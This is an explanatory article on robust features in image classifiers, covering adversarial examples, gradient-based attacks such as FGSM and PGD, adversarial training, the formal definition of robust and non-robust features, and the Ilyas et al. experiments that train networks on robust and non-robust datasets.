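# Robust features in vision models

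## Image classifiers, small perturbations and adversarial training

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "dog" or "airliner", to an image. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labeled images instead of programming by hand. To produce a label, a trained network computes many intermediate measurements of the image, called features. Changes to an image too small for a person to notice can completely disrupt some features. Features are called robust if they still predict the correct label under the most damaging small change that anyone can find. Researchers often also claim that people can recognize what robust features respond to, and that separately trained networks tend to have the same ones.

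### From image to label

To a computer, a color image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). A 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 numbers, and a 224-by-224-pixel image has 150,528. The network passes this list through a sequence of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and then applies a simple non-linear function to them. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, call the next-to-last layer the representation layer. The last layer is a linear classifier, which computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the representation layer's outputs. The network labels the image with the highest-scoring class.

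Everything about the image that affects the label therefore has to pass through the representation layer. For this reason, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats that layer's activations as the features a deep network uses.

Training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to reduce a loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. The training program computes the gradient of the loss, meaning how much the loss would rise or fall with a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over many batches of images. A network trained only on unmodified images is called a standard network.

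Most of the evidence about robust features comes from two datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. ImageNet, in its usual form, has over a million training photographs in a thousand classes. Training robust networks on all of ImageNet takes a lot of compute, so many experiments use a smaller version. Ilyas and colleagues used Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect). Springer and colleagues used the same classes for ImageNet-9, in which the images are also reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. Some early experiments used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

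### Adversarial examples

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes invisible to the human eye could make accurate networks misclassify images. The best-known case is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy shifted every pixel value in a photograph of a panda up or down by the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The two pictures look identical, but the ImageNet network GoogLeNet classified the second as a gibbon. An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. The difference between the two images is an adversarial perturbation, usually written $\delta$.

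The perturbation works because of its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear classifier, whose output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs. If each input shifts by a tiny amount $\epsilon$, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, every shift raises the output. The total increase is $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight, so it grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\epsilon$. For a linear classifier on a 224 by 224 colour image, shifting every value by 1/255 in this way has as much effect as switching about 590 inputs of average weight from zero to full brightness. Random noise of the same size does very little because its effects on the output mostly cancel.

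Researchers measure the size of a perturbation with one of two norms. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The perturbation radius, $\epsilon$, is the largest size allowed in the chosen norm.

Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and programs usually rescale these values to run from 0 to 1. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 16/255 therefore allows every value in the image to change at once by up to 16 of the original steps, about 6% of the full range. For example, a red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The usual benchmarks use smaller radii of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

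An $\ell_2$ radius limits the combined change across all the values in an image. With a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a perturbation can move a single value by half its range, or it can move all 3,072 values by a little over 2/255 each. Radii in the two norms are not interchangeable. A perturbation that moves every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, more than three times that radius. Both norms only roughly capture whether two images look the same to a person.

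### Searching for the worst perturbation

The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the quickest way to compute an adversarial perturbation. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, instead of the weights as in training, and then moves every value in the image by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that the gradient indicates will increase the loss. The method needs only one gradient computation. It works well if the loss changes roughly linearly across the allowed region and badly if the loss is curved.

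Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. Starting from a random point within the allowed region around the original image $x$, one $\ell_\infty$ step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

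Here $x^t$ is the current version of the image, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed region back to its edge.

Take the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, a radius of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale, and a red value that was originally 120. Suppose earlier steps have brought it to 127, and the gradient there is positive, so that more red means more loss. The step takes it to 129. That is 9 away from the original, one more than the radius allows, so the projection puts it back to 128. The same happens to every other value in parallel, and then the next gradient computation begins. (The $\ell_2$ version steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation if it has grown longer than $\epsilon$.)

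PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation, because the loss can have many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. They found many different peaks of nearly the same height and conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The experiment does not prove this, since the runs could have missed rare, much higher peaks.

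### Adversarial training

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss for one image and the current weights. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed images. In practice, for each batch, the program runs a few steps of PGD on each image, then updates the weights using the perturbed images with their correct labels. With seven PGD steps, every weight update needs about eight gradient computations instead of one.

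The resulting network is called robust, and the $\epsilon$ in the formula is its training radius. A radius of zero is equivalent to standard training, so robustness in this sense is a matter of degree.

Training on random noise is no substitute for adversarial training. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a standard network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples from the fast gradient sign method. Training with random shifts of $\pm\epsilon$ in every pixel left the error at 86.2%, while training on adversarial examples cut it to 17.9%.

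Robustness also depends on the quality of the inner search and the size of the network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks at large radii against the one-step method only, the networks fitted that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from unmodified images.

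### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Researchers measure a robust network's clean accuracy, which is the share of unmodified test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy, which is the share it still classifies correctly after the worst perturbation within a stated radius. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, the standard CIFAR-10 network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% at a radius of 8/255.

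Nobody can compute the true worst perturbation for a large network, so in practice robust accuracy means accuracy under some particular attack. An attack that fails on an image may have failed because no harmful perturbation exists, or because the search was poor, and the score counts both as robustness. A weak attack therefore overstates robustness. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows the pattern with nothing changing except the attack:

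| Attack at radius 8/255 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| One step (fast gradient sign) | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

For years each research group chose its own attack and tuned it by hand, which made results hard to compare and sometimes badly wrong. RobustBench lists defenses from major conferences whose robust accuracy turned out to be below 1%.

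AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, became the common check because it leaves the user nothing to tune. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two automatic versions of PGD, a targeted version of FAB, and Square, which needs no gradients. The same paper shows why one attack is not enough. A face classifier with a privacy defense kept 88.8% accuracy under Square alone, but 0.9% under each version of PGD and 0% under all four attacks together. The difference between a single attack and all four is usually smaller for networks with proper adversarial training. For one robust ImageNet network, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports 52.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and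 49.7% under AutoAttack.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, particularly for methods that add unusual components to a network. RobustBench records a lower figure when someone has found a stronger attack. MeanSparse, a method that alters a robust network's activations after training, scores 75.28% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack that the method's design did not weaken. Another entry, which adds a differential-equation block to a robust network, drops from 71.28% to 64.20%.

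As of 2026, the top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 74.97% under AutoAttack with a network that is not on the leaderboard. On ImageNet, the leaderboard's best network is a MeanSparse model with 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026).

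Robustness also reduces accuracy on unmodified images. Bunzel compared the 30 robust ImageNet networks on the leaderboard with standard networks of matching design and found that the robust ones were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these images.

### Targeted perturbations and transfer

The attacks described so far are mostly untargeted. They raise the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as success. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label $t$. It lowers $L(\theta, x+\delta, t)$, the loss the network would have if $t$ were correct, by stepping down its gradient. Success is harder to achieve, especially with a thousand classes, but more informative. A targeted perturbation has to produce what the network normally measures in images of class $t$, while an untargeted one may only have disrupted whatever the network was measuring.

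Computing any of these perturbations by gradient requires access to the network's weights, but anyone can then feed the perturbed image to a different network. Transfer is the effect that a perturbation computed on one network, the source, has on another. A targeted perturbation transfers in the strict sense if the second network also outputs $t$. Transfer attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. For example, the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 50.0% accuracy under seven steps of PGD computed with its own weights, and 64.2% when the perturbations came from a separately trained copy.

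Szegedy and colleagues found that networks with different designs or different training images often misclassify the same adversarial example, which is surprising because the networks are trained separately. The later linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how thousands of tiny shifts, each aligned with a network's weights, can add up to a large effect, and they thought it explained transfer as well. But shifts aligned with one network's weights will align with another's only if training has led both networks to measure something similar. Ilyas and colleagues looked for this similarity in the images themselves, in patterns that predict the label but that a change invisible to people can overwrite.

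## The definition of a robust feature

Ilyas and colleagues turned this idea into formulas for the simplest case, a task with two classes. The label $y$ is +1 for one class, say cats, and −1 for the other, say dogs. Training and test examples are pairs of an image and its label, $(x, y)$, drawn from the same data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. A feature is any function $f$ that takes an image and returns a single number. Examples include each unit of the representation layer, the redness of the top-left pixel, and a score for how furry an image looks.

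### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues first shift and scale each feature so that, over the whole distribution, its mean is zero and its variance is one. Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful. A feature is then $\rho$-useful, for some number $\rho > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho.$$

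The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over pairs from $\mathcal{D}$. The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive when the feature and label have the same sign and negative when their signs differ. If the two classes are equally common, the average is the ordinary correlation between feature and label, so it cannot exceed 1. The feature's usefulness is the largest $\rho$ that satisfies the inequality. Flipping the sign of a negatively correlated feature makes it useful.

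A useful feature is robust, or more exactly $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] \ge \gamma, \quad \text{where} \quad r(x,y) = \inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta).$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of allowed perturbations of the image $x$, for example all those with an $\ell_\infty$ norm of at most 8/255. The infimum, $\inf$, is the lowest value these perturbations can produce, so $r(x,y)$ is the product of the label and the feature after the most damaging perturbation. The adversary therefore picks a perturbation for each image separately, knowing both the label and the feature. The feature's robust usefulness is the average of $r(x,y)$ over the images.

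A useful, non-robust feature has usefulness clearly above zero but does not satisfy the second inequality for any $\gamma \ge 0$, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average.

A feature counts as robust for any $\gamma$ above zero, so one whose usefulness drops from 0.90 to 0.01 under attack qualifies, as does one that drops only to 0.84. The definition also gives no combined score for all of a network's features, so researchers have had to devise one separately.

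Other papers adjust the formulas. To handle more than two classes, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, let a feature return one number per class and average the number for the correct class. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, use the perturbation that most increases the whole network's loss and test whether the feature still correlates with the class. This test is easier because a feature could pass it but fail under a perturbation aimed at that feature alone. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), which deals with fog, blur and similar corruptions, defines robustness separately from any effect on predictions, so a feature can be robust but useless, which the original definition rules out.

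### A worked example

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a toy distribution simple enough to compute these quantities by hand. Each input is a list of numbers instead of an image. Suppose the list has 10,001 entries and the two labels are equally common. The first entry, the strong feature, equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 10,000 entries are weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus random noise with variance 1.

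The strong feature's usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A single weak feature has a usefulness of 0.03, and its sign matches the label 51.2% of the time.

The average of all 10,000 weak features still has a mean of 0.03 times the label, but the noise mostly cancels, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time. Dividing the average by $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.01^2} \approx 0.0316$ gives it unit variance. Its usefulness is then 0.03/0.0316, or about 0.95, which makes the average a better feature than the strong one by this measure.

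An adversary can now change every entry by up to 0.06, which is small next to noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label. Their average moves from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and its usefulness falls from 0.95 to −0.95. Its sign is now right only 0.13% of the time. The same shift takes the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, or from −1 to −1.06, and leaves it with a robust usefulness of 0.84. Its sign is still right 95% of the time. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) uses a variant of the definition that measures usefulness by accuracy instead of correlation, and under that variant the strong feature loses nothing.

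*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) explains the difference with a formula. For any feature that is a weighted sum of the inputs, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the radius $\epsilon$. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the penalty is $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, divided by the typical size (root mean square) of the weighted sum. Both features have absolute weights that add up to 1. At $\epsilon = 0.06$, the strong feature, with a typical size of 1, has a penalty of 0.06, while the average, with a typical size of 0.0316, has a penalty of about 1.90. The strong feature has the higher robust usefulness at any radius above roughly 0.0016.

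### What each kind of training does with the weak features

The simplest loss that Ilyas and colleagues consider is the negative average of $y$ times the classifier's score. If the length of the weight vector is fixed, the loss is lowest when each feature's weight is proportional to its usefulness, which means 0.90 for the strong feature and 0.03 for each weak one. The strong feature then changes the score by 0.9 in either direction, while the weak features together contribute about 9 in the direction of the label, so they decide nearly every case. The loss does not distinguish robust features from non-robust ones, and the attack changes the weak features' contribution from about 9 to about −9.

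Adversarial training subtracts the radius from what each entry is worth. A weak feature is now worth 0.03 − 0.06 = −0.03, so giving it any weight makes the loss worse. The strong feature is worth 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84. The best classifier therefore puts all its weight on the strong feature. It is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack, but its clean accuracy is almost five points lower than with standard training.

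Tsipras and colleagues proved the same contrast for support vector machines, a standard kind of linear classifier, assuming slightly stronger weak features. They also saw it in linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens in MNIST. Standard training gave some weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold.

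No other classifier can avoid the trade-off on the toy data. Suppose the adversary reverses the weak features of a +1 input whose strong feature is correct. The result looks just like an unmodified −1 input whose strong feature is wrong, so a classifier has to give both the same label. To be accurate on clean data, it must answer −1, which is wrong for the attacked input. Attacked inputs of this kind are 19 times as common as the clean inputs they resemble (95% against 5%), so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

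Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, object that this attack does not produce proper adversarial examples. The sizes above show why someone might think so. If the strong feature is +1 and the weak features average −0.03, the odds that the input belongs to class −1 are more than three million to one, so an observer who knew the distribution would conclude that the adversary had changed the true class. Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, calls a perturbation relevant if it changes the true class and irrelevant if it does not. The definition of Ilyas and colleagues treats every allowed perturbation as irrelevant, because $y$ stays the same whatever $\delta$ is. This is reasonable for photographs at small radii, since a person looking at the perturbed dog still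 sees a dog, but the definition assumes this fact about human perception.

The toy data may also be a poor guide to how much accuracy a model must lose to become robust, though they help explain why standard training relies on non-robust features. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) reports that images of different classes in test sets seem too far apart for a small perturbation to turn one into the other, and concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not intrinsic to image classification. Ilyas and colleagues likewise describe a distribution on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but standard training finds an accurate, non-robust one.

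### The geometry of the data and the adversary's norm

Ilyas and colleagues analyzed a second model in which each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points. An input with label $y$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $y\mu_*$ and covariance $\Sigma_*$, a matrix that records how widely the points spread in each direction. Standard training estimates both by maximum likelihood, and the resulting classifier predicts

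$$\mathrm{sign}\left(x^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu\right).$$

Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ divides by the variance in each direction, so the classifier is very sensitive in directions where the data hardly vary.

A classifier uses two directions in its input to predict a label. In the wide direction, the class means are at +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. In the narrow direction, they are at +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Every class mean is two standard deviations from the midpoint, so either direction alone predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time. The classifier's weights are 1/0.25 = 4 for the wide direction and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for the narrow one. A perturbation with an $\ell_2$ length of 0.2 covers only a tenth of the distance between the class means in the wide direction. The same perturbation can move an input from one class mean to the other in the narrow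 direction, which is therefore a useful but non-robust feature.

It is non-robust because the classifier and the adversary measure distance differently. The classifier in effect counts standard deviations (the Mahalanobis distance), and the adversary's limit is in plain $\ell_2$ length. Ilyas and colleagues proved that the harm an attack does depends on this mismatch. They let the adversary pay a price $C$ for distance instead of keeping to a fixed radius, and found that the attack raises the loss by

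$$\sum_i \left[\left(\frac{C\sigma_i}{C\sigma_i - 1}\right)^2 - 1\right],$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the variance in direction $i$. The term for a direction grows without limit as its variance falls toward $1/C$. For a given total variance, the sum is smallest when the data spread equally in all directions, and the two measures of distance then agree up to a constant factor. The loss in this theorem measures how well the estimated distribution fits the attacked data, so it is not a count of wrong labels.

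Adversarial training leaves the estimated means alone and inflates the variances. A true variance $\sigma$ becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^2}{4}},$$

where $\lambda$ depends on the radius and $1/\lambda$ is zero when the radius is. In the two-direction example, a radius of about 0.33 gives $1/\lambda = 0.1$. The wide direction's variance goes from 0.25 to 0.43, and the narrow direction's from 0.0025 to 0.117, a 47-fold increase. The weights become 2.3 and 0.85. The narrow direction had ten times the weight of the wide one and now has a little over a third of it. Ilyas and colleagues interpret adversarial training as imposing a prior, a preference that comes from the choice of norm and not from the data.

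### What robustness depends on

A different norm can reverse which features are robust. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, studied the toy data of Tsipras and colleagues under the $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. An $\ell_1$ budget of 2 is enough to flip the strong feature from 1 to −1. Spread over 10,000 weak features, the same budget moves their average by 0.0002. With the sizes used above, Goh's formula gives these values:

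| Allowed change | Strong feature | Average of weak features |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| $\ell_\infty$, radius 0.06 | 0.84 | −0.95 |
| $\ell_2$, radius 1 | −0.10 | 0.63 |
| $\ell_1$, radius 2 | −1.10 | 0.94 |

Values below −1 are possible because the scaling to unit variance applies only to unmodified inputs. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier can withstand both the $\ell_\infty$ and the $\ell_1$ attack on these data. Any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer. "Robust" therefore always means robust to a stated set of perturbations, and Tsipras and colleagues note that the right set depends on the application.

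Robustness also depends on the data distribution, even when the task stays the same. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images toward 0 and 1, which makes the pictures look harsh but leaves the objects recognizable. They trained new networks on the altered images. Standard networks were about as accurate as before, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks at 8/255 rose from 43.2% to 79.7%. The experiment measured whole networks, so it is only indirect evidence about individual features.

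The same paper has a more direct, theoretical example, in which the pixel values are uniformly random and the label depends on whether the first one is above one half. With a radius of 8/255, an adversary can fool a perfect classifier on about 6% of inputs. The inputs can be rearranged, without losing information, so that the label depends on whether the average of all 3,072 values is above one half. The adversary can then fool a perfect classifier on at least 91% of them.

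A feature's usefulness also depends on the task. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) found that non-robust features do not always help a network that learns a single class and flags everything else. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) reports that features that help with classification do not necessarily help with other training objectives.

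Usefulness is an average, so a useful feature can also be wrong about particular images with no adversary involved. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unmodified ImageNet images. The standard network alone was right on 5,002 of them, and the robust network alone on 2,140. They attribute the standard network's errors on those 2,140 to non-robust cues that contradict the label, and found that filtering out fine detail corrected 31.8% of the errors. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard network was wrong on all of these images to begin with, so any change could only improve its score. Pasting the fine detail onto other images produced the same wrong answer in just 0.17% of cases, so whatever misled the network depended on the rest of the picture.

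### Robust features mixed with noise

Goh pointed out that the definition is flawed because a feature can count as useful and non-robust without using any non-robust information about the label. For example, one can take the strong feature from the toy data, add the average of 10,000 entries of pure noise, scaled to unit variance, and rescale the sum. The mixture has a usefulness of 0.90/√2, or about 0.64, all of it from the strong feature. But a shift of 0.06 per entry moves the noise part by 6 before rescaling, which lowers the robust usefulness to about −3.6. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature.

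The problem matters because useful but non-robust features are not easy to find by inspection. Goh examined the principal directions of CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs and found that the directions with finer detail were both less useful and less robust. None stood out as useful but non-robust. To get such a feature, Goh had to combine directions, by pooling many weak ones, as in the toy data, or mixing a robust useful one with a non-robust useless one.

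*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) agrees that the definition allows a non-robust feature to be a mixture of a robust feature and noise, but argues that such mixtures alone cannot explain the experimental results. In one experiment, the researchers slightly perturbed every training image so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then relabeled the image to match. The new label was the same for all images of a given original class. If the network's non-robust features were all mixtures, the perturbations would have flipped only the noise. The robust part would still have matched the original class, so a new network trained on the new labels would have learned to associate that part with the wrong class and should have failed on ordinary test images. Instead, new networks classified 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared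 with 10% for guessing.

This is good evidence that some non-robust features predict the label on their own. It does not show how many of a network's non-robust features are mixtures, and the formulas cannot distinguish the two kinds. Goh called finding a definition that distinguishes them an open problem.

Some adversarial examples involve no useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that exploit quirks of one network and do not transfer to others. When Crawford and colleagues made similar examples and applied the random flips, crops and color changes used in training, the attacked network returned to the correct label about 86% of the time, while ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label about 95% of the time. A successful attack therefore does not by itself show that the network relied on a non-robust feature.

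### Human meaning and agreement between networks

Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Mouton and colleagues also describe them as uninterpretable to humans when they introduce the term. Neither formula refers to human perception. A feature that compares the brightness of a thousand scattered pixels could remain correlated with the label after every change of up to 8/255, yet have no pattern a person could recognize. Conversely, an adversary limited to changes of that size can erase a faint but visible texture whose light and dark areas are ten steps apart on the 0–255 scale.

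Tsipras and colleagues suggest that training a network to be insensitive to small perturbations should bring it closer to human vision, because people are insensitive to them too. But a network and a person can ignore the same small changes and still rely on different large patterns. To find out what robust features respond to, researchers have to visualize them. One way is to create inverted images, which researchers optimize until a network represents them almost as it represents a chosen target image.

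The formulas also involve only one function and one distribution, so they don't compare two networks. On the toy data, any very accurate classifier has to use the weak features, so separately trained classifiers share them. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that this may be why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Robust classifiers share the strong feature because there is only one. If the data had several, two classifiers could each be robust while relying on different ones. A photograph of a dog has many parts a classifier could use, such as the ears, snout and legs, and only measurements on trained networks can show whether two networks use the same ones.

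## Extracting robust features from a trained network

A researcher can test one feature at a time against the definition, but not every possible function of an image. Ilyas and colleagues therefore used the features of an existing adversarially trained network. They edited its training images until, as far as possible, only those features still predicted the labels, and then trained a new network on the edited images in the ordinary way. Because this training included no attacks, any robustness in the new network must come from the images.

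### Inverting a robust network

Call the robust network $C$ and the features it uses $F_C$. These are the outputs of its representation layer. The edited images should come from a new distribution $\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\widehat{\mathcal{D}}_R}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] = \begin{cases} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] & \text{if } f \in F_C \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

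In words, the features in $F_C$ stay as useful as they were, and every other feature becomes useless.

For CIFAR-10, $C$ was a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, with an $\ell_2$ training radius of 0.5. Each training image $x$ with label $y$ served once as a target, and the procedure for it was as follows:

1. Draw a starting image $x_0$ at random from the training set, without looking at any labels.
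2. Feed both images to the network and measure the distance between their representations, $\|g(x_0) - g(x)\|_2$, where $g$ is the function from pixels to the representation layer.
3. Compute the gradient of this distance with respect to the starting image's pixels, and move the pixels by a step of length 0.1 in the direction that shrinks it. Clip any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the changed image, 1,000 times in all, and save the result with the target's label $y$.

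The saved picture is an inverted image. The method resembles PGD but has no perturbation radius. A thousand steps of length 0.1 could cover a distance of 100, and no two CIFAR-10 images are more than about 55 apart, so the image can in principle end up anywhere. On Restricted ImageNet, the training radius was 3, and the inversion took 2,000 steps of length 1.

The random start is there to make all the other features uninformative. Suppose the target is a dog and the starting image is a truck. The representation layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 outputs and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so many different images can match the dog's representation, and the search may well settle on one that keeps something of the truck. Now take a feature $f$ outside $F_C$, such as a faint texture typical of dogs. If the search leaves it alone, its value in the inverted image is whatever it was in the truck.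 The next dog might start from a frog, and the one after that from another dog. Because the starting image is independent of the label, and features have a mean of zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x_0)\right] = \mathbb{E}[y]\,\mathbb{E}[f(x_0)] = 0.$$

Starting from the target itself would achieve nothing, since the representations would match immediately and every non-robust feature would stay in place.

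The argument relies on the assumption that changing the pixels to match the features in $F_C$ does not affect features outside the set. Ilyas and colleagues state this assumption but could not check it, because they had no list of the other features. The assumption is strong because all features are computed from the same pixels. If giving the truck a dog's ears also gives it some of the dog's faint texture, that texture will again predict the label.

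$F_C$ contains the features a robust network uses, which may differ from those that meet the definition of a robust feature. Adversarial training penalizes errors of the whole network, so a single unit could fail the definition while others compensate for it. For this reason, Ilyas and colleagues say only that the edited images "primarily" contain robust features.

### Training on the robust dataset

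Ilyas and colleagues call the full set of inverted images, with their labels, the robust dataset. They trained new networks on it without adversarial attacks and tested them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. They also built a control, the non-robust dataset, by inverting a standard network in the same way.

| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | Robust accuracy, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 |
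|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standard training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, standard training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Robust dataset started from noise, standard training | 84.10% | 48.27% | 29.40% |
| Non-robust dataset, standard training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Non-robust dataset started from noise, standard training | 45.60% | 1.50% | 0.0% |

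At the smaller radius, 0.25, standard training on the robust dataset gives about ten times as much robust accuracy as standard training on the original images. Standard training therefore does not always produce a fragile network, and fragility depends partly on what the training images contain. The robust network's features are also enough, with little help from others, to classify about 85% of ordinary test images. To check whether the attack was too weak, Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 PGD steps and tried a second attack loss. Accuracy at radius 0.25 leveled off at about 48%, but a later re-test with stronger attacks found much less robustness.

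The control matters because inversion alone might make a dataset "robust", for instance by smoothing away fine detail. It does not, since networks trained on the non-robust dataset had almost no robust accuracy. The name "non-robust dataset" is a little misleading, because a standard network also uses robust features, so its inverted images should contain both robust and non-robust features. These images mostly look like their starting images. A typical one might look like a truck and carry the label "dog", yet a network trained on such images learned to recognize dogs in ordinary photographs.

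Another worry is that the inverted images encode the weights of the network that produced them, so that the new network is just a copy. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the original, which makes copied weights an unlikely explanation.

When the procedure starts from random noise instead of an unrelated photograph, and runs for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, the robust dataset works about as well, and somewhat better at the larger radius. The non-robust dataset works much worse, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest this is because its images have become too unlike the test images.

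A network trained on the robust dataset is still less robust than the original, with 48% robust accuracy at radius 0.25 compared with 82%. Some of the loss is ordinary overfitting. The new network had 77.33% robust accuracy on the inverted images it was trained on, 62.49% on inverted versions of the test images, and 48.27% on the ordinary test images. About half of the drop comes from moving to unseen images, and the other half from moving from inverted images to ordinary ones.

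### Relabeled adversarial examples

The robust dataset shows what a network can do with mostly robust features. To see how much a standard network relies on robust features, Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which they changed only the non-robust features of each image.

A 100-step targeted PGD attack changed each training image until a standard network assigned it to a new class $t$, which then became its label. The $\ell_2$ radius was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet. Both allow a change of about 2/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. To a person, the new training set looks like the old one with wrong labels.

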